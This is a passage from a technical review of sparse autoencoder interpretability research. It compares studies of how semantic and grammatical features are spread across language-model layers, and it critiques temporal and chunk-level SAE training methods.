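FRC = 2 · PS · PN / (PS + PN)

PS is high if adding the phenomenon turns the feature on, and PN is high if removing it turns the feature off. GPT-4o then checked the ten best features for each phenomenon. The average FRC of the chosen features for English ranged from 0.75 for morphology to 0.82 for syntax, so the method found features of similar quality in all four areas.

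To find out where these features are active, Jing and colleagues ran another 50 English sentences through the model. They ranked the phenomena at each layer by how often and how strongly their features were active, kept the top ten, and grouped the layers into four stages.

| Layers | Stage | Examples from the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Morphology and basic syntax | past tense, plural nouns, passive voice |
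| 3–8 | Complex syntax and early pragmatics | relative clauses, ellipsis, metaphor |
| 9–16 | Discourse and pragmatics | tag questions, subjunctive mood, politeness |
| 17–31 | Deep semantics and rhetoric | personification, metaphor, imperatives |

A phenomenon can drop out of a top ten because others have become stronger, so this apparent replacement may only be a change in ranking. For example, the past tense may still have active features at layer 20 but rank eleventh. The stages also overlap, with metaphor appearing in the second and fourth and politeness in the third and fourth. Their boundaries are approximate, since an overview diagram in the same paper starts the last two stages at layers 8 and 16 rather than 9 and 17.

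The paper also reports the chosen features' average peak activity at five layers, and these figures fit poorly with the idea of replacement. Activity rises with depth in all four areas, but that may reflect only a change of scale between layers, so the useful comparison is between syntax and semantics at the same layer.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 8 | Layer 15 | Layer 24 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
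| English syntax | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 1.66 | 2.59 |
| English semantics | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.34 | 2.01 |
| Ratio, English | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Chinese syntax | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 2.32 | 3.37 |
| Chinese semantics | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 1.41 | 2.18 |
| Ratio, Chinese | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

In the late layers, the ratio falls in Chinese but stays well above 1, and in English it rises slightly. If meaning replaced grammar, the ratio should fall below 1. At layer 30, well into the "deep semantics" stage, the syntactic features are still the most active of the four groups. The order of the stages suggests that meaning replaces grammar, but the feature strengths show that grammar persists and that whether it declines relative to meaning depends on the language.

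Neither result measures how distinct the families are. "Semantics" also has an unusual meaning here, covering phenomena such as similes, causality and quantifiers. A feature for brain science, a typical semantic feature by the paraphrase test, belongs to none of the four areas. The late stage therefore shows where figurative language is prominent but not where topics are.

### Shares of features by layer

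The most complete count of features by depth is in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), a study of why the middle layers of language models best predict brain activity in people listening to stories. The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 features on every fourth layer of GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model from 2019. GPT-4 then assigned each feature to exactly one of five categories, based on the 20 tokens that activated it most and a little of their context.

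The semantic and syntactic categories correspond roughly to the two families. "Lexical" features respond to surface form. A feature counts as "prediction" if its activity correlates above 0.5 with the model's uncertainty about the next token, as estimated from that layer. The rest are "other".

| Layer | Semantic | Syntactic | Lexical | Prediction | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 22% | 55% | 5% | 10% |
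| 8 | 18% | 27% | 38% | 9% | 8% |
| 16 | 35% | 24% | 17% | 15% | 9% |
| 24 | 41% | 22% | 11% | 18% | 8% |
| 32 | 33% | 19% | 7% | 28% | 13% |
| 40 | 24% | 15% | 5% | 35% | 21% |
| 44 | 22% | 13% | 5% | 37% | 23% |

Between the first layer and the middle one, the share of semantic features grows from 8% to 41%, while the share of lexical features drops from 55% to 11%. The syntactic share is 22% at both layers. In the second half of the model, semantic and syntactic features both decline as prediction features increase, and the ratio of semantic to syntactic features stays between 1.6 and 1.9.

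The counts could also explain why the two families seem most visible in the middle layers. Together they make up 63% of the features at layer 24, compared with 30% at layer 0 and 35% at layer 44. Anyone browsing the dictionaries would therefore find clear examples of both most often in the middle layers, even if the families were equally distinct at every depth.

The late decline in the semantic share depends partly on how Guo and colleagues defined the categories. Each feature gets only one label, even if it has a clear meaning and also tracks the model's uncertainty. When they raised the cut-off for prediction features at layer 24 from 0.3 to 0.7, the prediction share fell from 24% to 11% and the semantic share rose from 37% to 44%, so about half of the features that left the prediction category became semantic. In the late layers, where the prediction category is much larger, a stricter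 cut-off could raise the semantic share by more.

Two graduate students in computational linguistics checked 500 features per layer. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's κ of 0.81 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). However, the text puts overall disagreement at 14%, which is inconsistent with the detailed results for layer 24, which imply about 21%. The students kept 82% of the features GPT-4 had called semantic and 86% of those it had called syntactic. They moved only 4% of the semantic features to the syntactic category and 3% the other way, so most disagreements were about whether a feature had any clear pattern. Such figures for every layer would allow a rough test of branching, because semantic and syntactic features should be confused less often as the two families separate.

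A result from Guo and colleagues comes closer to measuring how distinct semantic features are. They used features to predict the brain scans of eight listeners, and compared the semantic features with an equal number of random ones from the same layer. The correlation with the scans was 0.098 for semantic features and 0.091 for random ones at layer 4, 0.285 and 0.198 at layer 24, and 0.132 and 0.107 at layer 44. For syntactic features, it stayed between 0.105 and 0.128 from layer 4 to layer 36. Features labelled semantic therefore stand out most from the rest of the dictionary in the middle of the model, as branching would predict. But the comparison depends on what the scans can detect, and the syntactic features had no random baseline of the right size.

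### Features that are active on many tokens

Most features are active on a small fraction of tokens, but some, called dense features, are active on more than 10%. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) sorts the dense features in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, using automatic tests instead of written labels. For example, it finds features that track position by measuring how strongly activity along a feature's direction correlates with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text.

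Researchers describe a shift from structural features in the early layers to semantic ones in the middle and output-oriented ones at the end. Features that track position in a sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10. The early layers also have features that separate content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) from function words such as "the" and "in". Whether a token was a content word predicted whether such a feature was active with an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Narrower categories, such as verbs, were less predictive.

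The semantic features of the middle layers are unusual because the content they track changes from text to text. At layer 12, two features with nearly opposite directions tracked facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one article, but healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one feature or the other and used a language model to judge which feature's examples the continuation resembled. The judge found 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text and 71% when they came from other texts. A label based on examples from many documents would therefore probably be too vague to classify these features as semantic or grammatical.

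In the last layer, 21 of the dense features, about a fifth, promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter.

This sequence is only weak evidence that meaning replaces grammar. Position in a paragraph is a surface property by the definitions used here, and the test for content words captures only a coarse grammatical distinction. The classification also tends to undercount word-class features, because when a feature passed two tests, Sun and colleagues assigned it to the category they trusted more, and they ranked word class below everything except one purely geometric category. They explained less than half of the dense features, and the dense group is itself very small. The figures for the last layer imply about 100 features out of 16,384.

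Sun and colleagues also took the subspace that the densest features span at each layer and calculated its median angle to the corresponding subspace at every other layer. Layers 0 to 4 shared much the same subspace, layers 10 to 22 shared a different one, and the last few layers differed from both. The dense features therefore change direction in a few steps rather than gradually. These angles do not show whether grammatical and semantic features move apart, which would require measuring the angle between the two groups within each layer.

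### Features for particular languages

Late layers also contain features for individual languages. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched for them in Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, with about 131,000 SAE features per layer. They used texts in 15 languages and calculated how often each feature was active in each one. To measure how evenly a feature's activity is spread, they converted these rates into proportions pₖ that add up to 1 and took the entropy:

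H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

The entropy is 0 for a feature active in only one language and ln 15, or about 2.7, for one equally active in all 15. The final selection was stricter. A feature had to be active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the texts of some language, and its rate in every other language had to be less than half its highest rate. For example, a feature active on 40% of French tokens and 15% of Italian tokens could count as French, but at 25% in Italian it would count as shared.

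Only 540 of roughly two million features met the criterion for being specific to one language, and most of them were in the middle to late layers. Features shared by two to eight languages had a similar distribution, while those shared by nine or more were concentrated in the early to middle layers. Similarly, Jing and colleagues compared 24 phenomena in Llama-3.1-8B and found that Chinese and English shared more features in the first 16 layers than in the last 16.

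Andrylie and colleagues interpret this as support for the view that early layers turn words and syntax into language-independent meanings, middle layers process those meanings, and late layers translate them back into a particular language's words and syntax. If so, replacement is wrong about the late layers, because grammar would become important again when the model has to produce a well-formed continuation. The mix would then change direction with depth, which a comparison of only two layers could easily miss.

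A feature for French could respond to French vocabulary, accents, articles or verb endings, so it is not necessarily grammatical. The selection does not distinguish between these possibilities. The label for one English feature in the last layer mentions numbers, dates, conjunctions, prepositions and punctuation.

The SAEs in this study also work on the output of each layer's MLP rather than on the residual stream, so they show what a layer adds, not what has accumulated. Even if they found few grammatical features in the middle MLPs, the residual stream there could still contain plenty of grammatical information from earlier layers.

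### The layer that matters most for a prediction

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, report results that seem to reverse the usual order. They trained one dictionary on vectors from several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each token, their method picks the layer between 3 and 11 whose vector appears to matter most for predicting the next token. The score for layer l is

sₗ = ∇J · hₗ

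where hₗ is the vector at layer l, J is the log-probability of the next token, and ∇J is the gradient of J with respect to hₗ, that is, how J responds to small changes in each coordinate. The score estimates how much log-probability the model would lose if hₗ were set to zero.

GPT-4o sorted 100 features from this dictionary into four types. Zeng and colleagues recorded which layers the method chose on the tokens where each feature was most active. The last row of the table shows the choices over all tokens, added up from their layer-by-layer figures.

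| Feature type | Layers 3–5 | Layers 6–8 | Layers 9–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word or word family | 55.1% | 10.1% | 34.8% |
| Concept expressed by different words | 74.7% | 1.5% | 23.8% |
| Contextual or discourse pattern | 75.7% | 22.3% | 2.0% |
| Token-level, syntactic or noise | 25.5% | 34.4% | 40.1% |
| All tokens | 36.6% | 26.1% | 37.3% |

Zeng and colleagues' method selected concept features mostly from the shallow layers. Token-level and syntactic features were spread most widely, with 40.1% of their selections coming from the deepest band. Zeng and colleagues do not take this as evidence against the usual view of layers. They say that view describes what a layer encodes on average, while their method finds the layer to which a particular prediction is most sensitive. A token's word class could be readable at every layer even though the prediction depends most on the token's vector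 at layer 10. Likewise, a layer could contain many semantic features that have little effect on the next-token prediction.

The distinction is sound, so the table cannot be used to refute any hypothesis about the contents of layers. The table also shows less about syntax than the 40.1% suggests. The background rate is 37.3%, the share of choices over all tokens that fall in the same band, and the syntactic type is close to it. Concepts depart more strikingly from the background because they come from the shallow layers so often.

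Even that result is uncertain, because 87% of the features draw all their selections from a single layer, so dozens of tokens for one feature count as little more than one observation. In a check on 100 features, GPT-4o classified 38 as concept features, 23 as syntactic and six as discourse. If the depth analysis had a similar mix of types, one syntactic feature would account for about four percentage points, and 40.1% would be about nine features.

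The types do not match the two families either. The syntactic type includes punctuation and noise, and its two published examples, titles such as "Mr" and the day numbers in dates, are surface features. A feature for comparisons, active on "than" and "compared", is classed as a contextual pattern, although it partly tracks grammar. Examples within a type also come from very different layers. A feature for imposing and enforcing rules comes almost entirely from layer 3, while one for evaluative words such as "positive" and "adverse" comes only from layer 11.

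The choice of layer also depends on the scoring method. Zeng and colleagues standardise the scores across layers before picking the highest. This doesn't change which layer scores highest, because it subtracts the same mean from every score and divides by the same number, so any bias towards layers with large gradients remains, though they say standardising prevents it. When they removed what each layer had added and measured the effect directly, the share of choices in layers 9 to 11 rose from 37% to 45%. When they set each layer's whole vector to zero, every choice fell on layer 3, because damage at an early layer affects everything after it. These differences favour the hypothesis that there is no common trend, at least for measurements of predictive importance.

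### What counts as the middle

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "middle". Dividing the layer number by the number of layers gives a rough common scale.

| Study | Model | What lies in the middle | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jing and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers | Discourse and pragmatics, layers 9–16 | 28–50% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, 48 layers | Largest semantic share, layer 24 | 50% |
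| Sun and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 26 layers | Stable subspace of dense features, layers 10–22 | 38–85% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 16 layers | Band called "middle", layers 6–8 | 38–50% |

A layer at 60% of the depth is in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, but it falls in the deepest band of *ScopeSAE* and the late semantic stage of *LinguaLens*. That late stage starts at layer 17, or 53% of the depth, which is still in the central third of the model. The findings that meaning is prominent "late" in Llama-3.1-8B and "in the middle" of GPT-2 XL may therefore refer to nearly the same relative depth. *ScopeSAE* provides no evidence about the final layers, because its deepest candidate layer is at 69% and its method excludes the last four layers.

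Relative depth is a crude scale because two models may be at different stages of processing halfway through. One alternative is to align layers by how far the prediction has progressed. Guo and colleagues tried to read the next token directly from each layer of GPT-2 XL, with an accuracy of 3% at layer 0, 45% at layer 24 and 78% at layer 44. Comparing models at layers with equal accuracy would show whether the semantic peak occurs at a particular stage of processing or just at the halfway point.

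### Following features from one layer to the next

To learn whether semantic and grammatical features develop from the same earlier features, researchers have to match individual features across layers, because the share of each type at each layer doesn't reveal this. Lerner, Balcells and colleagues analyse statistical relationships between features in adjacent layers in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*. They find that many features pass through from the previous layer, some can be expressed as approximate logical combinations of earlier features, and some become more specialised.

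Guo and colleagues compared the directions of features in GPT-2 XL and found that 72% of those at layer 24 had a match at layer 20 with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and 41% had one above 0.7. Two random directions in a space of 1,600 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.025, so these matches are very unlikely to be accidental. But directions with a similarity of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart, so a feature could still change what it responds to between the two layers.

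Even if most features persist over four layers, few may persist over many layers. If 72% of features had a match at every four-layer step, and the steps were independent, about 14% (0.72⁶) could be traced from layer 24 to layer 0. The real share could be much higher if the same stable features survive every step, or lower if matches are rarer in the early layers, where the mix changes fastest.

Missing matches are also hard to interpret, because each layer has its own SAE and two SAEs can divide the same information differently. One SAE might have a single feature for plural nouns, while the next has separate features for plural people and plural objects. It would look as if a feature had branched, even though the plural information had not changed. Training two SAEs on the same layer and matching their features would provide a useful baseline. If only 72% matched there too, the unmatched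 features between layers 20 and 24 would not be evidence that the model had changed anything.

With such a baseline, researchers could compare the hypotheses by classifying the features at both ends of each match. If semantic features replace grammatical ones, many grammatical features should have no descendants and many semantic features should have no ancestors. If the two families branch from common ancestors, some features should respond to both meaning and grammar and have descendants in each family. If the families were separate from the start, features should descend mainly from others in the same family. None of these studies reports the families of matched features, so the high rate of matching supports persistence but not branching.

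The combinations that Lerner and colleagues describe could even reduce the separation between semantic and grammatical features. If a later feature is active only when earlier features for medicine and for plural nouns are both active, it responds to words such as "surgeons" and "vaccines". Changing either the topic or the number turns it off, so it fails both the semantic and the grammatical test.

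## Training an autoencoder to separate the two kinds

The researchers discussed so far trained an SAE first and sorted its features afterwards. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, divide the features during training, with one block for what stays the same from token to token and another for what changes. They report that this separates semantic from syntactic features without using labels for either. If so, this would be stronger evidence than a count of labels, because nobody chose which features belong to which kind.

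### Slow meaning and fast syntax

The method relies on semantic features staying active over longer stretches of text than grammatical features. In the sentence "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy", the topic is plant biology throughout, so a feature for that topic should be active on every token. A feature for plural nouns should be active only on "plants". Bhalla and colleagues take the idea from a 2004 model by Griffiths, Steyvers and colleagues, in which meaning is a long-range property of a document and syntax consists of short-range dependencies.

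The autoencoder is based on two assumptions about a token's vector, which it models as a combination of a slow part and a fast part. The first is that the slow part is nearly the same for any two tokens in a text. The second is that the slow part alone is enough to approximately reconstruct the vector, and the fast part supplies the rest. The second does not follow from the first, since a topic could persist for pages and still account for little of each vector.

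Bhalla and colleagues developed the method because they think ordinary SAEs favor shallow features, such as one for "The" at the start of a sentence. They think this is more likely to happen because training treats every token as an isolated example than because language models contain little deep meaning. As evidence that SAEs favor shallow features, they list more than 50 features for the word "the" in one public dictionary. But the feature numbers in that dictionary go above 30,000, so the list covers only about 0.2% of it. The count by Guo and colleagues is also evidence against the claim, since semantic features far outnumbered lexical ones halfway through GPT-2 XL.

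### The training objective

The first 20% of the dictionary is the high-level block H, and the other 80% is the low-level block. If x̂ is the vector rebuilt from all the features, as before, and x̂_H is the one rebuilt from the features in H alone, the reconstruction loss has two terms:

L_nested = ‖x − x̂_H‖² + ‖x − x̂‖²

The first term requires the high-level block to rebuild the vector alone. The second lets both blocks rebuild it together, so the low-level block learns to correct the high-level block's errors.

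This nesting comes from Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025. A Matryoshka SAE trains a small dictionary inside a larger one, so that the small one learns general features and the rest of the dictionary adds specific ones.

Nesting alone does not separate meaning from grammar. In the toy dictionary from the first section, the token "rules" has the vector (3, 1), with the topic of rules along the first axis and the plural along the second. Ignoring biases, the nested loss is 1 if the high-level block contains only the topic feature, 9 if it contains only the plural feature, and zero if it contains both. Training therefore puts the largest components of the vector in the high-level block, whatever they represent, and will put both kinds of feature there if the block has room.

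The contrastive loss is what introduces timing. Training uses pairs of adjacent tokens, mostly from different texts. For each token, the loss compares the high-level activities z with those of the preceding token in the same text and with those of the preceding tokens in the other pairs:

ℓᵢ = −ln [ exp s(zₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, zₜ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾) / Σⱼ exp s(zₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, zₜ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾) ]

Here i is the token's own pair, j runs over all pairs in the batch, and s is the cosine similarity. The similarity is 1 for identical patterns of activity and 0 for patterns with no active features in common. Bhalla and colleagues average this term over the batch, add the same calculation from the preceding tokens' side, and add the result to the nested loss with a weight of 1.

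Suppose the batch has two pairs, and a token has a similarity of 0.9 to its true neighbor and 0.1 to the token from the other text. The exponentials are about 2.46 and 1.11, so the fraction is 0.69 and the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the two similarities are equal, the fraction is one half and the loss is about 0.69. A feature that is always active does not lower the loss, because it makes every pair of tokens more similar. Activities are never negative, so the best possible similarities are 1 and 0, which still give a loss of about 0.31.

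The contrastive loss applies only to the high-level block, so features in the low-level block can change freely from token to token. In the high-level block, the loss favors anything that neighboring tokens share with each other but not with other texts. This includes language, writing style and whether the text is computer code, as well as topic.

### What the two blocks contain

Bhalla and colleagues trained temporal SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160m, a small open model with 12 layers, and on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Each dictionary had about 16,000 features, including about 3,300 in the high-level block. On average, 20 features were active on each token. For comparison, they trained an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE with the same 20:80 split.

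Bhalla and colleagues tested the dictionaries on the last 20 tokens of each question in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Each token had three labels, which they call semantics (the subject of the question, such as professional medicine), context (the question it came from) and syntax (its word class according to an automatic tagger). They trained probes on the best 1, 5, 10 or 20 features for each label, and on the full dictionary.

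The temporal SAE did clearly better than the other two on subject and question, and about as well on word class. Results were similar on Wikipedia and other web text. However, these results are for whole dictionaries, so they show that topics became easier to read, but not that topics and grammar were separated.

Probing each block separately is a more direct test, but the paper's main text and appendix describe the results differently. According to the main text, the blocks specialise, and the low-level block can identify word classes by itself. According to the appendix, the high-level block does have more information about subject and question, but syntactic information is "equally spread" between the two. The separation is therefore one-sided, with only topic information concentrated in one block.

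In the Matryoshka SAE, the first block accounts for nearly all the performance on all three labels, and the second block is much less predictive, as expected from the nested loss alone. The contrastive loss adds usable word-class information to the low-level block but does not remove it from the high-level block.

The toy dictionary suggests a reason. Suppose the token before "rules" has high-level activities of 3 for the topic and 0 for the plural. The similarity between the two tokens is then 0.95 with the plural feature in the high-level block and 1 without it. If the similarity to the other text stays at 0.1, moving the plural feature out lowers the contrastive loss by only about 0.015 but raises the first reconstruction term by 1. The real balance depends on the scale of the vectors, but keeping a fast signal in the slow block can reduce the total loss.

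Bhalla and colleagues also varied the method on Pythia-160m and measured how the accuracy of five-feature probes changed.

| Change to the method | Subject | Question | Word class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random token up to 24 positions back | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Put half the dictionary in the high-level block | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Put a tenth of it there | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
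| Penalise change between neighbors, without the contrast | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

A simple penalty on change does not work as well as the contrast with other texts (last row). Comparing tokens over a longer distance made it much easier to tell which question a token came from, but slightly harder to tell its subject (first row), so the slowest information is partly about the individual passage, not only its subject.

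Word-class accuracy fell when the low-level block shrank to half the dictionary. The drop suggests some specialisation that the per-block probes do not show, though the results have no error margins.

### Smoothness as a criterion

To check whether the high-level features really are slow, Bhalla and colleagues measured the largest change in each active feature between neighboring tokens, relative to the change in the model's vector:

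Δ = average over active features of maxₜ |fᵢ(xₜ) − fᵢ(xₜ₋₁)| / ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖

They averaged this over many texts. Lower values mean smoother features.

| Model | SAE | Whole dictionary | High-level block | Low-level block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | Temporal | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-160m | Matryoshka | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Pythia-160m | BatchTopK | 0.13 | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2b | Temporal | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
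| Gemma-2-2b | Matryoshka | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-2b | BatchTopK | 0.13 | – | – |

In both temporal SAEs, the high-level block is smoother than the low-level block, but each dictionary as a whole is about as smooth as those of the other SAEs. The training seems to have moved fluctuating features into the low-level block without reducing overall fluctuation.

One weakness of the measure is that it records only the largest jump. If the model's vector changes by the same amount at each step, a feature with activities of 0, 4, 4, 4 gets the same score as one with 0, 4, 0, 4, though only the first behaves like a topic. Weakly active features also look smoother.

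Bhalla and colleagues therefore tried three other measures, which compare rapid and slow variation within each feature. On one, based on wavelets, the temporal SAE's blocks score 3.85 and 13.96, a much wider gap than the Matryoshka SAE's 7.94 and 9.17. On another, based on Fourier analysis, the temporal SAE scores 0.75 and 0.91 and the Matryoshka SAE, which has no contrastive loss, scores 0.77 and 0.89, so most of that gap appears without the loss.

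A replication raises further doubt, suggesting that the training does not reliably produce a slow block and a fast one. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) retrained temporal SAEs on the same layers of the same two models, as a baseline for their own method in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*. Their smoothness scores matched the original scores on Gemma-2-2b, but the order was reversed on Pythia-160m, with 0.18 for the high-level block and 0.11 for the low-level block. They also measured how much of a feature's signal remains in the model's vectors some tokens after the feature was active, and found no clear difference between the blocks.

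Their own method does not decide in advance which features are slow. Each feature has a state h, which combines its previous state with its current activity a:

hₜ = λ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) aₜ

The number λ is learned separately for each feature, using only the reconstruction error. If λ is 0.9 and the feature is not active again, 35% of its state remains after ten tokens. If λ is 0.1, only 1% remains after two tokens.

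The learned values covered a broad range rather than forming two distinct groups, with many fast features and a small tail of slow ones. The slow features carried topic information. Luo and colleagues joined MMLU questions from different subjects and trained probes to identify the current subject. Probes using the slowest features did nearly as well as probes using features chosen with the subject labels, which supports the premise that topics change slowly.

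The evidence was weaker for the other half of the premise, that fast features are grammatical. Fast features were active on nouns more often than chance would predict, while slow features tended to be active on punctuation and conjunctions. A judge who looked only at the tokens where the features were active might therefore label the slow features grammatical, even though their states track the topic.

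### Steering with slow features

Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether temporal SAEs are better for steering. They chose about 30 concepts, such as medical case reports and court citations, and looked for a matching feature in their temporal SAE, their Matryoshka SAE and a public Matryoshka SAE, all for Gemma-2-2b. They raised each feature's activity to various strengths, and a language model graded the output from 0 to 3 for the presence of the concept and for coherence.

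The temporal SAE gave the best trade-off between the two. At high steering strengths, its feature for medical case reports still produced a readable case report, whereas the Matryoshka feature for medical research produced a string of repeated digits. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to the way steering usually activates a feature on every token, which is normal for a slow feature but not for one that responds to a single word.

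They describe this as steering with high-level features, but their published list of 29 entries does not quite match that description. Seven of the temporal features have numbers beyond the first fifth of the dictionary, which puts them in the low-level block. These include features for vaccines, smells and breastfeeding, so the low-level block contains semantic features too. The high-level block has a feature for words related to "Colorado or colon", which seems to respond to shared letters.

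The comparison may also favor the temporal SAE, because 14 of the matching features from the Matryoshka SAE come from its second block, which tends to hold more specific features. None of the entries is a clearly grammatical feature, so the experiment cannot show whether grammar can be steered separately.

### Speed and kind

Information in a text can be slow or fast, and it can concern meaning or grammar, which gives four combinations.

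| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The subject of an exam question | A city mentioned once |
| Grammar | The past tense of a narrative | The word class of a token |

Bhalla and colleagues' probes test only for meaning that changes slowly from token to token and grammar that changes quickly. Every token in a question has the same subject label by construction, while word class changes at almost every token. The results would therefore look much the same if the blocks separated information by how quickly it changes rather than by whether it is semantic or grammatical. A better test would add labels for slowly changing grammar, such as the tense of the whole passage, and for quickly changing meaning, such as whether a token names a person or a place.

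Grammatical information often stays the same over many words. In "The keys to the old cabinet in the hall are missing", the model has to keep track of the plural subject for seven words to predict "are". A story can stay in the past tense for hundreds of pages, and a list can repeat the same structure in every item. Bhalla and colleagues saw something similar when they joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question, and looked at the eight most active features. One feature responded to quoted speech and another to formal language, and on the biology question activity rose and fell with each answer option.

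Many semantic features are also active only briefly. A history of music may mention Vienna once, and a feature for Vienna should be active only there. The word "not" is a single token but can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Features for both would fit naturally in the low-level block, as the feature for vaccines apparently does.

Word class also captures little of syntax, as the earlier sentences about the mango and the plot twist show. The word-class probe of Bondielli and colleagues did well on input embeddings alone, so a block full of features for individual words could pass this test without representing any sentence structure.

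The low-level block contains word-class information without being explicitly trained to capture it. The block supplies whatever the high-level features leave out, and much of that, like word class, changes from token to token. Word class is also present in the original vectors, so almost any dictionary that reconstructs them well will contain it. Bhalla and colleagues plotted the activities of ordinary BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on two-dimensional maps, and tokens clustered by word class there as well. The result is good evidence that the information is present, which is the weakest of the three levels.

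The result does not show that the two kinds can be separated. Removing the low-level block would not remove word-class information, because the high-level block holds just as much of it. Removing the high-level block might work better for topic information, since the low-level block holds less of it, but some would remain.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of depth, because Bhalla and colleagues did not compare layers within any model. They used layer 8 of 12 in Pythia-160m (67% of the way through) and layer 12 of 26 in Gemma-2-2b (46%) because public SAEs were available for comparison at those layers. They also briefly trained a temporal SAE on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and saw similar clusters. One could test the branching hypothesis by training temporal and Matryoshka SAEs at every layer and checking whether the extra separation from the contrastive loss is largest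 in the middle.

The link between slow features and meaning needs a stricter test. A passage about vaccines tends to repeat the word "vaccine", so a slow feature could be responding to the repeated word rather than the topic. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, proposes comparing temporal and ordinary dictionaries trained on the same model, layer and text, with the same size and sparsity. The test texts would independently vary how continuous the meaning is, how much words repeat and whether the discourse changes abruptly.

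### From tokens to passages

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also think ordinary SAEs favor surface features, but they train SAEs on chunks of 32 to 512 tokens instead of adding a constraint between neighbors. Their SAEs encode each chunk by averaging its token vectors. The Mean-Chunk version rebuilds this average. Cross-Chunk predicts the average of the adjacent chunk, which the model has processed separately. Joint-Chunk does both.

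Averaging weakens signals that change from token to token. Suppose each plural noun adds 1 along some direction, and two passages of 64 tokens contain five and seven plural nouns. Their averages differ by only 0.03. If a medical topic adds 1 on every token, the averages of a medical and a non-medical passage differ by 1. Since the loss squares errors, missing the topic difference adds about a thousand times as much to the loss as missing the plural difference. Averaging therefore mostly removes the faster signals before a chunk-level SAE is trained, so the SAE does not sort features into two families.

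Wang and colleagues tested whether the resulting features respond to the same meaning when the wording changes. In one test, they took passages that contained backtracking, in which someone abandons a plan and tries another, and had a language model remove words such as "wait" while keeping the backtracking. The Mean-Chunk feature for backtracking detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the features from a BatchTopK SAE and a temporal SAE detected less than 5%. The test was hard on the token-level features because the rewrites deliberately removed words they had responded to. On the original passages, the temporal SAE had the best recall across the five types of reasoning tested.

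Wang and colleagues also counted the semantic features in a random sample of 1,000 from each SAE. All the SAEs used layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base and the same training text. Each had 65,536 features, with an average of 128 active at a time. For each sampled feature, they gave a language model ten passages that strongly activated the feature, without identifying the SAE. A feature counted as semantic if at least six of the passages shared a semantic or functional concept and no surface rule was enough to explain the pattern.

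| SAE | Features that passed |
|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 17.2% |
| Temporal | 16.8% |
| Mean-Chunk | 34.8% |
| Joint-Chunk, three alternative settings | 29.5–34.4% |

With samples of this size, the difference between BatchTopK and temporal SAEs could easily be due to chance, so the contrastive loss did not make semantic features more common in the dictionary as a whole. It could still have concentrated them in the high-level block, which would supply about 200 of the 1,000 features, but the census does not report the blocks separately. Wang and colleagues also used their own version of the temporal SAE, whose contrastive loss is much sharper because it divides similarities by 0.1. This reduces the loss in the earlier example from 0.37 to about 0.0003.

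The features outside BatchTopK's 17.2% are not necessarily all shallow. A feature could also fail because the judge found no pattern in its passages, and the published totals do not separate the two kinds of failure. The rules for surface features also include "named entities" and "local syntax", so many grammatical features would fail. A feature for Vienna would fail too, although it would be semantic under the paraphrase rule of Shafran and colleagues.

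The doubling from 17.2% to 34.8% is too large to be chance, and it happened with the same layer, training text, dictionary size and sparsity. The share of semantic features in a dictionary therefore depends heavily on how researchers train it. Comparing that share between two layers is informative only if they used the same training method for both.

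## Whether the split comes from the model or from the method

A training loss can force a dictionary to split into semantic and grammatical features, and unreliable labels can make a dictionary look split when it isn't. But even an ordinary SAE with accurate labels could split its features into two families in a way that the language model does not. The split could come from the text, the SAE's random initialization, the size of its dictionary, or how common different words are.

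### Dictionaries from random networks

Text itself has structure, whatever model is used. "Vegetables" is a rare word that mostly occurs in passages about food, while "of" occurs in nearly every paragraph. An SAE could therefore find a feature for each of these words even in an untrained network.

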